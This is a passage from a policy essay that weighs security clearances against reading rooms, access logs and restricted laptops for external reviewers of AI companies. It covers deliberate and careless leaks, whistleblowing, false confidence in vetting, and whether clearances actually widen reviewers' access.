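| Disclosure from conscience | Little effect beyond the fear of punishment | Little help if the troubling fact is part of her job | Keeps the documents in, but not the story | Identifies suspects afterward; may deter some people |
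| Carelessness | Little effect beyond training | Strong, because nobody can let slip what they never saw | Strong for lost files, weak for conversations | Can catch a misdirected file quickly |

Clearance works best against foreign recruitment. It could find a foreign tie that the other three controls would miss, before the reviewer saw anything. But most known spies seem to have started spying after they were hired, so a company would still need to limit what a recruited reviewer could collect. Reading rooms would hinder someone like Ding, who moved text from Google's files to a personal account, but not someone who could memorize documents as Montes did. A foreign company that wants exact technical details would get much less from a spy who had to remember them, though.

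Disclosure from conscience is the hardest of the three to prevent. A reviewer who discovers that a model is dangerous can cause a scandal without taking a document, by telling a reporter what she read. Narrowing her access until she can't find such things would defeat the purpose of hiring her. Logs might show who had read the relevant file, but they might not deter a reviewer who is willing to be identified and accept the consequences, as Edward Snowden was when he named himself.

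Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. None clearly covers a reviewer who reveals a finding because she thinks the public should know about a danger. Some people would call her a whistleblower, and if she were right about the danger, stopping her could do more harm than the leak.

A lawful way to report concerns, such as Transluce's right to take disputes to a board committee, might help more than any of the four controls. The FRONTIER Act would create another by requiring licensed assessors to describe in their reports any material limit on their access. Such rules give an unhappy reviewer an alternative to leaking, though nobody has tested how often reviewers would use it.

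Carelessness may matter more than either kind of deliberate leak. For test results and similar data, which make up much of what safety reviewers read, accidental exposure is the only risk that Hurel and colleagues rate as high. These ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues call for data on how well the controls work. They recommend security training, secure environments and software that stops data from leaving. They list personnel screening as a control against theft and misuse, but not against accidents.

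Reading rooms can prevent many accidental leaks, but they work better for reading a 50-page risk report than for checking a million model transcripts, which requires software. A ban on notes would also make a reviewer more likely to misremember the evidence. A company laptop that can't export files offers similar protection and still lets her run an analysis.

Logs also have a drawback for the reviewer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) explains that a model's owner may want to monitor evaluators to check their security and whether they stay within agreed limits. From the same records, the company would learn which problems a reviewer was pursuing and could prepare its answers. As a compromise, an independent custodian could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak, but that would give up the chance to spot trouble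 early.

### Unearned assurance

Unearned assurance is more confidence in a safeguard than the evidence supports. It becomes dangerous when people act on it. For example, a company might decide that a cleared reviewer doesn't need a restricted laptop or that nobody has to check her logs.

Trust in a previous check can lead officials to drop or postpone another. The best evidence is the case of Aldrich Ames, in which investigators put their inquiry into his money on hold because he had passed a polygraph and been reinvestigated. Montes is a second example, because the Defense Intelligence Agency relied partly on an old FBI investigation when it gave her access.

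Other lapses among cleared people are weaker evidence, because they have different explanations. Manning's supervisors, for instance, kept her at work because they were short of analysts, not because she had a clearance.

However, clearances and strict controls can exist together. The Defense Intelligence Agency searched the bags of cleared employees, and the NSA recorded what its employees printed.

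These cases show that vetting sometimes leads officials to relax, but not how often, or whether an AI company would do the same. To help find out, researchers could ask security staff at AI companies to set the terms for a series of fictional reviewers, identical except that half have a clearance. If the staff placed fewer restrictions on the cleared reviewers, the results would show which safeguards they were willing to give up.

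Screening could lose its benefit if the company became even modestly less careful afterward. In the forty-reviewer example, screening reduced each person's risk to 0.8 percent. If less care then raised that risk to 1.2 percent, the chance of at least one leak would be 38 percent, compared with 33 percent before screening.

### A credential that opens access

A supporter of clearances can accept most of these objections and still want reviewers cleared. On this view, the main benefit of a clearance is giving a competent person access. A reviewer who sees more is more likely to find a dangerous flaw, and finding one could matter far more than a small change in the chance of a leak.

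Deep access seems valuable. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. They base all such auditing on deep access to non-public information. Hurel and colleagues also expect full access to a model's internals and documentation to produce the most accurate risk assessments.

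Hurel and colleagues describe an OpenAI program, Trusted Access for Cyber, that vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive versions of the company's models. The program can be useful even if it can't predict which researcher will misuse a model, because the alternative may be to deny all of them access.

In the forty-reviewer example, if screening cut each person's risk to 0.8 percent, a company could admit 50 screened reviewers and face the same 33 percent chance of a leak as with 40 unscreened ones. That could be an excellent trade, provided the company understood that it was gaining ten reviewers without reducing its overall risk of a leak.

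The reply is strongest for government secrets. A reviewer without a clearance can't lawfully read classified intelligence about attempts to steal AI models, or the details of the government's classified hacking tests. If she needs that material to judge whether a company's defenses are adequate, a clearance is worth the trouble regardless of its effect on leaks.

Clearances would give reviewers more access to company files only if companies now restrict access because reviewers lack them. Anthropic gave METR broad access without requiring clearances. It removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other developers, and that reason would still apply if every METR employee held a Top Secret clearance. OpenAI may have limited conversations with its staff more to control information than because it doubted the reviewers' backgrounds.

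Companies could say in advance which files, models and employees they would make available only to cleared reviewers. Clearances would have real value to reviewers and the public if that list were long, but if a company could name nothing, its reviewers would spend months on vetting and gain no additional access.

Companies should also keep their other safeguards when they open their files to reviewers. A reviewer needs only a credential the company trusts to get access, so even a certificate with no real screening behind it could be enough. A mistake about a reviewer would do much less damage if she still worked on the company's restricted laptop and someone still checked the logs.
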